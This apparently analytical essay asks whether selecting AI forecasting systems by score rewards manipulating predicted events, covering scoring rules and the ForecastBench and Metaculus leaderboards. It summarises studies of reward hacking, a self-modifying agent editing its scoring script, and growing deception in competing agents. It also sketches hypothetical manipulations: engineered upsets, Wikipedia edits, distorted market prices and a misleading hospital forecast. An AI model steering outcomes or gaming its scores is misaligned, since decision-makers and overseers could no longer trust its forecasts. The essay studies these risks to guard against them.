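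The closest recent experiments select among agents built on large language models, but not for forecasting. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put 20 agents in a market where they earned money by answering arithmetic problems. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents received no feedback and didn't know how the market paid them, so they couldn't plan around its rules.

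Each market ran for 25 rounds, and Pilgrim and colleagues repeated each condition ten times. In one condition, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In another, they paid no fines but paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. A third condition replaced agents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
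|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens made the agents much less accurate, although the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and made fewer mistakes, so selection for short answers also favored wrong ones. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". Each run had only about 48 replacements, yet in eight of the ten runs the entire final population descended from one original agent.

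The random condition helps rule out prompt rewriting as the cause of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy rose in that condition, though not significantly, so if rewriting had any effect, it probably improved prompts on average. In terms of the Price equation, selection reduced accuracy even though transmission may have increased it.

Something similar could happen to forecasters if influence is correlated with a trait that selectors reward. Suppose customers prefer forecasters who sound confident, and readers act more readily on confident forecasts. The customers would then select for influence without looking at scores. However, the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment could not influence the answers to their problems, so the experiment shows only that one trait can spread by association with another.

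Forecasting prompts for the same model may also differ too little in performance for selection among them to have much effect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports an evolutionary search for better forecasting prompts, in which the prompts barely affected performance. Differences between models, search tools or audiences may matter more.

Selection doesn't always favour agents that exploit their scores. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a second agent, which tried to improve programs. The loop kept a new version only if it did better on data hidden from the agent under test. In eight days it produced 100 candidates, counting the original, and accepted seven improvements.

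Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured score without a matching improvement in the real goal. On a separate set of 38 programming cases, the rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the loop had never selected for a lower rate. They don't know which changes caused the fall, but one candidate is an instruction reminding the model that its score would depend on hidden data and that it should prefer solutions that generalise.

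This is encouraging evidence for hidden tests, but it comes from one lineage and a small sample. The final agent also changed part of its own evaluation. If any one of a task's test cases failed, a scoring script crashed on all of them, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can repair its scoring script may also be able to corrupt it. A forecasting system with access to the record that settles a question would have the same opportunity.

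*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) raised a coding agent's benchmark score from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of self-modification. It found no harmful behaviour in its agents, but warns that such loops could amplify misalignment if the benchmark leaves out properties that people want. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed and revised their strategies between rounds. One agent's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when the rules allowed deception, and its deceptions became more frequent and more intense. But each agent learned from its own failures, so this is evidence about learning under competition, not about selection among finished systems.

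### How similar is this to the deployment of forecasters?

Selection is much faster in Krueger and colleagues' tests than in the market for AI models. In a population of 1,000 learners, a behaviour that always put a learner in the top 20% could spread from one learner to all of them in 12 rounds of copying. Those rounds take 12 steps in the fastest simulations. At four model releases a year, they would take three years, and no developer releases 1,000 competing versions each time.

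Forecasting systems can change faster than their underlying models. Each day, the forecaster in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reads news from 125 websites, writes questions that will be settled the next day, and uses the results to update its parameters and a store of written skills. It ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, a public leaderboard with new questions every week. *Live-Evo* (2026) updates a forecasting agent's memory from continuing feedback. In each week of a ten-week test, the agent had a better Brier score than the same agent without the memory.

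These systems shorten the learning cycle more than the selection cycle. Chen and colleagues found one day of questions too few to rank systems reliably, so they averaged results over several days. Questions that take longer to resolve delay selection further, because no one can rank forecasts of next year's election until it is over. Both systems also learn from their own record, as the Q-learner did. If their forecasts began to affect events, they might learn to exploit that influence without selection between systems, although neither project tested for this.

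The small tests also have a built-in way to influence the future that always works. Any prediction above 0.5 removes the other number's variance, and any cooperative move improves the next reward by 1. A real forecaster has to reach people who can change the event, and they may respond weakly or act against the forecast.

In one respect, though, deployment makes influence easier to select for. Krueger and colleagues' learners accept a loss now for a benefit at the next step, so selection has to act on a delayed effect. A forecaster that changes the event it is predicting gets the whole benefit in the score for that forecast. Selectors who rank systems on live questions would reward this influence even if they looked at only one question.

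A direct test, which none of these experiments was, would combine these features in a population of forecasting models. Published forecasts would affect the outcomes of only some questions. One group of models would be selected on live scores and another on backtests, while models in a control group would be replaced at random. If influence on outcomes became more common only in the group selected on live scores, that selection would be the likely cause.

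## Does influencing an event improve a forecaster's rank?

Influencing an event can improve a forecaster's score without improving its rank. If rivals answer the same question, making the event more predictable improves their scores too, and they may gain more than the forecaster who caused the change. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the selection argument, because selectors who keep only the best few systems choose by rank.

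### Rivals on the same question

In the earlier example, an event's probability starts at 0.5 and moves three quarters of the way towards a published forecast. Forecaster A publishes 0.9, which moves the probability to 0.8. Two rivals forecast the same event, but their forecasts don't affect it.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Error term | Variance term | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
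| Rival who foresees the shift | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rival who does not | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A beats the rival who stays at 0.5 but loses to the one who foresees the shift. The variance term is the same for everyone, so it cancels in any comparison. If A forecasts f, a rival forecasts g and the event ends up with probability q, then

A's loss − rival's loss = (f − q)² − (g − q)².

A rival who fully foresees the shift forecasts g = q, so A's disadvantage is (f − q)², the squared gap between A's forecast and the resulting probability. A can close this gap only by forecasting accurately, which here means forecasting 0.5. Influence therefore improves A's rank only against rivals who fail to anticipate enough of it. Any forecast between 0.7 and 0.9 beats A's, so a rival needs to foresee just over two thirds of the move from 0.5 to 0.8.

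The cancellation also occurs under other proper scoring rules. Boeken and colleagues split the expected loss under these rules into a gap between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, and a part that depends only on the resulting probabilities. The second part is the same for all forecasters, so it cancels when they are compared. Under the logarithmic score, for example, A trails the rival at 0.8 by about 0.044.

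Chan proved that slight influence can improve a forecaster's score for almost any event, but in this model it can also lower A's rank, even against a rival who doesn't notice the influence. In the earlier example of slight drift, A's best forecast of 0.65 moves the event from 0.6 to 0.6125 and lowers A's expected loss by 0.00125. A rival who stays at 0.6 gains twice as much, because the rival's expected loss falls by 0.0025. A forecaster who departs from the starting probability outranks a rival who stays there only if the event moves more than halfway towards the forecast.

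This changes the earlier example, in which 100 equally skilled forecasters, ten of them influencers, answered separate questions. Suppose they all answer the same questions and luck plays no part. If the influencers' forecasts of 0.9 move each event's probability to 0.8 and the other 90 forecasters stay at 0.5, the influencers still take the top ten places. If the other 90 foresee the shift, the influencers come last, and a developer who keeps the top 20 drops them all. But a few forecasters who foresee the shift aren't enough to keep the influencers out of the top 20. If only five of the 90 foresee it, those five come first and the influencers take the next ten places.

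### Relative scores

A relative score is a forecaster's score minus the average score of its rivals on the same questions. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying forecasters by relative score. The payments can add up to zero, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if their forecasts don't affect events. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* likens this scheme to betting.

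If all forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by relative score gives the same order as ranking them by their own scores. But the size of a relative score can reward influence even when the ranking does not. Suppose A has ten rivals, of whom eight foresee the shift to 0.8 and two stay at 0.5. The rivals' average loss is 0.178, so A beats the average with a loss of 0.17, even though eight rivals outrank it. In this example, A beats the average whenever more than one in nine rivals stays at 0.5.

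### Luck in the rankings

The forecaster with the better expected score reliably ranks higher only over many questions. On a single question, A's forecast of 0.9 scores better than a forecast of 0.8 whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time, even though 0.8 has the better expected score. The table shows how often A finishes strictly ahead if every question is like the example and the outcomes are independent.

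| Number of questions | A ahead of the rival at 0.8 | A ahead of the rival at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 38% | 68% |
| 100 | 8% | 99% |

A short contest can therefore reward influence even against a rival who foresees that influence perfectly. Over 100 questions, A finishes ahead of that rival only if fewer than 15 events fail to happen, and the expected number is 20.

Contests also change forecasters' incentives. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Exaggeration makes the score more variable, which can raise the chance of winning while lowering the expected score. If published forecasts affect the events they predict, exaggerating to win also influences those events, whether or not the forecaster intends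 it.

Forecasters who are far ahead have the opposite incentive, to moderate their reports. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, study a forecaster who knows the true probabilities while its rivals know nothing and report 0.5. Suppose each event has a 90% chance of going the way the informed forecaster expects. If it reports 0.9, it beats its rivals only when more than 70% of events go that way, but if it reports 0.7, the threshold falls to 60%. Reporting 0.7 therefore makes it more likely to win, and Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive can persist however many events there are.

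*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring method meant to reduce the role of luck. It scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, fitted to the outcomes, instead of against the outcomes themselves. On real forecasting data, it predicted forecasters' later performance better than the standard method did. It might also discourage forecasters from influencing events in ways their rivals don't foresee. If A influences an event and says 0.9 while every rival says 0.5, the method would compare A's forecast with a number near 0.5 and give A a bad score. But it would also give a bad score to a forecaster who said 0.9 because of correct private information.

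### Forecasts that guide a decision

Hudson uses relative scores to remove the incentive for influence when a forecast guides a decision. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for this patient can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected Brier score, a loss of 0.13, but the patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of death.

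The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. Each would describe a probability that the forecast can't change. But only the forecast for the decision the hospital makes can be tested. If an honest forecaster says 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital gives the care, and the expected loss is 0.16. If a dishonest forecaster says 95% with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital withholds the care, the expected loss is 0.09, and the false 95% forecast is never tested.

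Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can solve this problem with a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Hudson builds on this proof. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for a broader class of responses to forecasts, and mention competition between forecasters as a way to avoid it.

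Hudson proposes a joint scoring rule that gives each forecaster its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. If forecasters disagree about an option, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for it. The main theorem is that, with two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities, the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium, and the forecasts for that option are accurate. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts.

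The hospital example shows why the theorem works:

- **One forecaster lies about extra care.** A says 95% and B honestly says 20%. The hospital believes B and gives the care, and A finishes 0.56 behind because its forecast was wrong by 75 percentage points.
- **Both lie about extra care.** The hospital withholds it and the two forecasters tie. Either could then switch to the honest 20%, which would persuade the hospital to give the care and put the honest forecaster 0.56 ahead. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium.
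- **One makes the worse option look good.** A says the risk without extra care is only 10%. The hospital believes A and withholds the care, but B's honest forecast of 90% beats A's by 0.64.

The general proof starts from the fact that every forecaster expects a relative score of zero in equilibrium. With two forecasters, this follows because their scores always add up to zero and each can guarantee zero by copying the other. If the forecasters led the decision-maker to a worse option, at least one of them could report honestly and expect a score above zero, so the original forecasts weren't an equilibrium. A forecaster also gains nothing by pushing the decision towards an option whose outcome is easier to predict, because its rivals' scores improve by the same amount. The context swapping that Krueger and colleagues tested has a similar effect, because it passes the benefit of a changed environment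 to a rival.

The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the options that the decision-maker rejects, although a rival can exploit a large enough lie about one of them. The options must also be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about individual dishes, so the forecasters can still influence the choice of dish.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes, all options and all forecasters alike, only rules of this relative form can give the guarantee, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. Ordinary rankings on shared questions come close to this form because they also cancel the benefit of predictability. But the contest results show that trying to finish first differs from trying to maximise an expected relative score.

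The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, play an equilibrium, and don't collude. In the hospital example, two forecasters who pooled their ordinary Brier scores would both lie, since each would then lose 0.09 instead of 0.16. But coordination can also help when the decision-maker averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters. One honest forecaster may be unable to correct the average alone, but Hudson shows that the guarantee holds if groups can act together to exploit a dishonest rival for a better relative score.

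Conditional forecasts suit a hospital better than a bank run, because a bank run depends on the decisions of thousands of depositors. Hudson's forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) covers single published forecasts like those in the running example. One forecaster publishes first, and the others see that forecast before submitting their own, which stay hidden until the outcome. With relative scores, all of them give the same accurate forecast in equilibrium if one exists. In the bank run where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate forecasts, a forecaster then has no reason to avoid 0.6. But it also has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, so the bank run could still happen.

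### Training with relative scores

Hudson tested the joint scoring rule in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker read the forecasts and usually chose actions with a high expected value. The training gradients included the forecasts' effect on the decision, so ordinary training directly rewarded manipulation.

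The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of the relative score. In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy of its own forecast. In the other, it competed against a slightly different forecast that the same model made with some of its units randomly switched off. The results were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Value to the decision-maker |
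|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Relative score, either version | Rose, but less | Kept rising | Kept rising |

The model with the ordinary score scored best on the forecasts that could be checked against outcomes, because it steered the decision towards predictable actions. A selector who saw only those scores would have kept it over the more honest models.

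In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate decisions. Competing against an identical copy reduced manipulation about as well as removing the gradient through the decision. This is expected mathematically, because a change in the decision affects both copies' scores equally and cancels out. Competing against a slightly different forecast reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the gradient. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate forecaster gains from having its action chosen.

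The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, sampled more than two forecasters or trained the models on historical data first. But the competing forecasts always came from one model, so the experiments don't test rivals with very different knowledge. Hudson also used relative scores to train a model, not to choose between finished systems.

### When influence still pays

If forecasters answer separate questions, a predictable event benefits only those who were asked about it, so it can improve their rank. This is why the developer who compared versions from different seasons kept the one that always forecast 0.9.

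Absolute thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose a customer buys from any forecaster with an average Brier loss below 0.2. An honest forecast of 0.5 fails this test, but after A moves the event's probability to 0.8, A passes with a loss of 0.17. The rival who foresees the shift also passes, with 0.16, but the customer still buys from A.

Rivals also need a chance to respond to A's forecast. Suppose all forecasters submit in secret, and the organiser then publishes A's forecast. A can toss a coin to choose between forecasting 0 and 1, which moves the event's probability to 0.125 or 0.875 respectively. A rival who knows this strategy but not the result of the toss can do no better than forecast 0.5. A's expected loss is 0.125 and the rival's is 0.25, so A does better on average.

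Choosing at random which forecast to publish doesn't fully solve this. Hudson's post includes a proof that accurate forecasts may then not be an equilibrium, depending on how the event's probability responds to the published forecast. For example, suppose the event's probability is 0.6 if 0.6 is published, but 0.85 if 0.7 is published. Two forecasters both plan to say 0.6, and the organiser will publish one of their forecasts at random. A forecaster who switches to 0.7 gains 0.04 on its rival if the organiser publishes its forecast and loses 0.01 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.015.

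A forecaster may also know more than its rivals about its own influence, such as that a central bank reads its forecasts. A rival that always says 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that rival's score only adds a constant to A's, so A has the same incentive to influence the event as it would if scored alone. Hudson's post makes the same point about a rival that knows nothing. Hudson searched for a rule that would also work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists.

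Relative scoring can make secret influence more harmful. A commenter on Hudson's post describes a forecaster who bribes the favourite to leave an election and then bets on the opponent. Suppose everyone else gives the favourite a 90% chance. If a forecaster secretly guarantees that the favourite wins and forecasts 1, its Brier loss is 0.01 lower than its rivals'. If it guarantees that the favourite loses and forecasts 0, its loss is 0.81 lower. Its own loss is zero either way, so only a relative score rewards it more for causing the upset. Hudson replies that predictive models can, by default, act only by making predictions. That is less reassuring for a forecasting agent that can also send messages or place trades.

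Finally, rivals built on the same model may not correct one another. If two copies both forecast 0.9 and the event's probability moves to 0.8, they tie, and both outrank a forecaster who stays at 0.5. Hudson's post still suggests using copies, because they have the same knowledge. This works only if each copy treats its rival's forecast as fixed, so that it expects to gain by being more accurate. If it instead assumes that the other copy will match its forecast, it expects a relative score of zero for every forecast and has no incentive to be honest.

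## What do forecasting leaderboards select for?

The main forecasting leaderboards of 2026 reward skill, but also luck and closeness to market prices. An entrant could influence some of the events they score, though the organisers report no case of this. Even strong influence on a few questions would change an entrant's score by less than the noise in the top entries' scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems compete against each other and against its best human forecasters.

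### ForecastBench

Anyone can enter ForecastBench with a system built on a language model, using any tools or extra training. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the institute publishes 500 questions every two weeks and entrants have one day to answer them. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from stock prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia figures and similar data. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and forecasting sites such as Metaculus.

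Entrants answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 0.7 and the event happened, the price's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the price.

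The institute converts the average adjusted score, a, into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(a + C)).

C is the average squared error of the price across all market questions. It changes as more questions resolve, so a forecaster's index can change without any new forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they had made their forecasts in July 2024.

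New systems join the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, but a preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone, usually after about ten days. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. On the main leaderboard, a system from Cassi AI became the first to outrank the superforecasters on market questions. By 11 August, its index on those questions was 76.6, one point above theirs.

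The institute says these results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, since the confidence intervals overlap substantially. The comparison also relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters and the latest systems answered different questions two years apart. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus holds a bot tournament every four months, with a $50,000 prize pool. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions.

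Metaculus scores bots with a form of relative score based on logarithms. To compare two teams on a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, it takes 100 times the logarithm of one team's probability divided by the other's. A score of −1 therefore means that the first team gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the second. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record of the top ten bots, combined into a team, against the team of Pros:

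| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have almost caught up with the Pros. In summer 2026 the gap between them was far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026. This was the first AI win, but Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

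### Could entrants influence the outcomes?

ForecastBench's timetable leaves time for forecasts to affect the events they are scored on. The institute publishes the forecasts one day after submission and starts resolving them about two weeks after submission. But to change an event, a reader would have to find the relevant probability in a file of 500, believe it and have some power over the outcome.

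Forecasting systems have less opportunity to exert influence through their forecasts on Metaculus. In the spring tournament, each question was open to bots for only an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts from the Pros. On the main Metaculus site, readers see a median of all forecasters' predictions, which a single entrant can barely change.

Some people do act on forecasts from companies that compete on these leaderboards. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use the company's system when making trading decisions, and that this is probably having a small effect on markets. Those customers get their forecasts from Mantic rather than from a leaderboard, but their actions could still improve Mantic's rank if they affected an event that a leaderboard also scored.

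An entrant could also influence an outcome directly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an entrant could forecast a change in a Wikipedia figure and then make it. Other editors might reverse the edit before the institute recorded the answer.

On market questions, an entrant could instead distort the price that the institute uses to measure difficulty. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the market price is 0.9. If an entrant pushes the price down to 0.7 on the day forecasts are due, the price's expected squared error rises by 0.04, and the adjusted score of everyone who answers that question improves by the same amount. Systems that answered the same questions would all improve relative to systems from other rounds and to the superforecasters, who answered their questions in 2024, but their ranking among themselves would not change. Distorting the price would be easiest in a thin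 market, where a small trade moves it.

The difficulty adjustment increases the reward for causing a surprise, as the relative scores do in the example of the bribed election candidate. If the market price implies a 5% chance of an event, an entrant who secretly causes the event and forecasts 1 scores 0.90 better than the price. If all 250 market questions in a round resolve, that one event improves the entrant's average by 0.0036, almost as much as strong influence on 5% of the questions would.

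The published rules address influence on outcomes only in general terms. Bastani and colleagues invite any forecasting method based on a language model and don't mention such influence. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) bans human involvement in the forecasts, and Metaculus may remove any participant it believes has cheated. The organisers' reports and Dominus's analysis describe no case of an entrant influencing an outcome, but they also don't describe a search for such cases.

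However, entrants have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Some numeric questions have only whole numbers as possible answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but Metaculus set them up as if any value were possible. Some bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without better knowledge of the outcome. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different format when it finds them. This exploit needed only an unusual forecast, whereas changing an event requires some way to act in the world.

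Future benchmarks may test forecasts that are more closely tied to decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a test of conditional forecasts, like those in the hospital example. The institute is also using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe what follows. Researchers could also measure a forecast's influence this way, by replaying a game with and without showing the forecast to the players.

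### How large would influence be beside luck?

If a system gains 0.08, as in the first section's example of strong influence, on 5% of its questions, its average Brier score improves by 0.004. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, at 0.117 and Grok 4.20, a model from a year later, at 0.102. Influence on this scale would therefore equal about a quarter of that year's progress.

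ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment doesn't necessarily remove the gain. In that example, a forecast of 0.9 moves an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives the forecaster an expected squared error of 0.17. If the market price was still 0.5 when forecasts were due, its expected squared error is 0.25, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.08. If traders had already moved the price to 0.8, the adjusted score would be +0.01. Because the institute publishes the forecasts only after recording the price, traders could foresee the forecast's influence only if they learned of the forecast some other way.

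A gain of 0.004 is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Dominus estimates that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 0.040. That implies a standard error of about 0.009. If two equally skilled systems had independent errors of that size, giving one of them an extra 0.004 would raise its chance of finishing ahead from 50% to about 62%.

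A difference of 0.004 could still change the published order, because Cassi led the superforecasters by only about 0.005 on market questions. Influence could therefore decide who ranks first without anyone being able to tell it from luck. Detecting a difference of 0.004 at two standard errors would take 10 times as many questions if three quarters of the variance in the two systems' errors is shared, and 40 times as many if none is.

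Choosing the best of many records increases the role of luck. If 500 systems had equal skill and independent errors with a standard error of 0.009, the top system would score about 0.027 better than its skill warranted. That is almost seven times the gain from influence. In practice the figure is smaller, because systems differ in skill and share some of their errors when they answer the same questions. But even among ten equally skilled systems that share three quarters of their error variance, the top one would score about 0.007 better than its skill warranted.

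The same comparison holds for Metaculus. Under its logarithmic score, a bot that raises an event's probability to 0.8 by forecasting 0.9 scores about 15 points more, on average, than a rival that stays at 0.5. If this happened on 5% of questions, it would add about 0.7 points to the bot's average lead over that rival. In spring 2026, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

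Both organisers try to limit the effects of luck. The Forecasting Research Institute makes new systems wait 50 days because early rankings are unstable. Dominus reports that even after that wait, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. Metaculus ranks bots by total rather than average score, so a bot can't win by getting lucky on a few questions. In spring, one bot had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. Ranking by total score also rewards reliability, since a bot that crashes misses points.

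Metaculus also guards against luck when it picks the ten bots that face the Pros. It ranks the bots on questions the Pros didn't answer, then scores the team on questions the Pros did answer, so any luck that may have helped a bot join the team doesn't carry over to the comparison. A customer could likewise choose a system on one set of questions and judge it on another. This would not remove the effects of influence, because a system that influences events could do so for both sets of questions.

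### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench, copying is a better strategy than most entrants' own forecasts. Each market question comes with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculated what a system would score by submitting that price unchanged:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always forecasts 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
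| The institute's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a system that submitted the market price unchanged. The institute's test models, whose figures are medians over many runs, improved their index by about 16 points when given the price, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged.

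Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is slightly more accurate than the older price they saw. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results deserve attention because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. But about 90 of the 527 might be no better or worse than the market, and if so, chance alone would make about two of them look significantly better without the correction.

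Many systems' forecasts are very close to the market price. One anonymous entry in the top 30 gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its questions. This doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster may reach the same answer independently, and some systems may look up a more recent price. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some referred to it in their explanations.

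Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. Its example is US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, where superforecasters barely changed their forecasts unless the Fed gave a signal, and turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

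Rewarding closeness to the market price probably discourages forecasts that influence events. A forecast that repeats the price gives readers no new reason to act, while one that departs from it might. Most entrants would therefore improve their rank by becoming less influential. Near the top of the leaderboard, however, a system has to depart from the price to beat it. Its forecast could differ from the price because it is better informed than the market or because it will change the event.

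### Gambling and hedging

Contests can also reward gambles, especially when several questions depend on the same event. Suppose ten questions each have a 50% chance of resolving yes. An honest forecaster says 0.5 on all of them and a gambler says 0.9. If the outcomes are independent, the gambler wins only when at least eight of the ten resolve yes, which happens about 5% of the time. If all ten depend on one event, such as a jump in the price of oil, the gambler wins half the time.

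Metaculus gives less weight to questions whose outcomes may be correlated. Without this weighting, the top ten bots in spring 2026 would have been the same, except that the eighth and tenth would have swapped places. ForecastBench requires forecasts for up to eight dates on each dataset question, and the outcomes on those dates are probably correlated too, because a share price that is high one week is often still high the next.

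A team with several entries can gamble with less risk. In the example with one underlying event, if a team entered one system forecasting 0.9 and another forecasting 0.1, one of them would certainly beat the honest forecaster. Metaculus allows each user only one bot that can win prizes. ForecastBench ranks multiple entries from the same team, and three from the company Torchcast led its preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. Teams may enter several systems to compare designs, but a customer who sees only a team's best result should take into account how many systems it entered.

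Weak forecasters have the strongest incentive to gamble. Monroe and colleagues analyse a contest on one event between a forecaster who knows its probability and a rival who knows nothing. The rival does best by forecasting 0 or 1 at random, and the informed forecaster does best by rounding its forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is more likely. If the event has a 10% chance of happening, the rival still wins 30% of the time.

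A forecaster with a large lead may hedge instead, as in the earlier example of reporting 0.7 rather than 0.9. Monroe and colleagues also find that two competitors report almost honestly when each has a realistic chance of winning and is uncertain enough about what the other will report. The top bots on Metaculus may be close to this situation because their scores are too similar to tell apart, but the proof covers only two forecasters.

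The scoring rule and the prizes also affect what leaderboards select for. On Metaculus, a bot that says 99% instead of 90% gains about 10 points if it is right and loses 230 if it is wrong. Metaculus (2026) reports that 38% of the prize winners in autumn 2025 limited how extreme their bots' forecasts could be, and that these winners tended to score higher than the other winners. They were probably protecting against mistakes more than hedging strategically, since one misread question can erase much of a bot's lead. In the 2026 Metaculus Cup, the human participants shared the prize money in proportion to their points, which gave them less reason to gamble on finishing first than a winner-take-all prize would have.

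### Scoring forecasters against each other's forecasts

WOMAC, the method Srinivasan and colleagues propose for reducing the role of luck, protects good forecasters from being penalized when unlikely events happen. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A forecaster who said 6% was almost exactly right but has a squared error of 0.88 against the outcome. If the other forecasts combine to give an estimate of 4%, their squared error against that estimate is only 0.0004.

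To score one forecaster on one question, the method works as follows:

1. Set aside that forecaster's predictions and the outcome of that question.
2. Use the other questions to find the combination of the remaining forecasters' predictions that best fits the outcomes.
3. Apply this combination to their predictions on the question that was set aside.
4. Score the forecaster by the squared distance from the result.

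A simpler version averages the predictions of the most accurate forecasters and scores everyone against that average.

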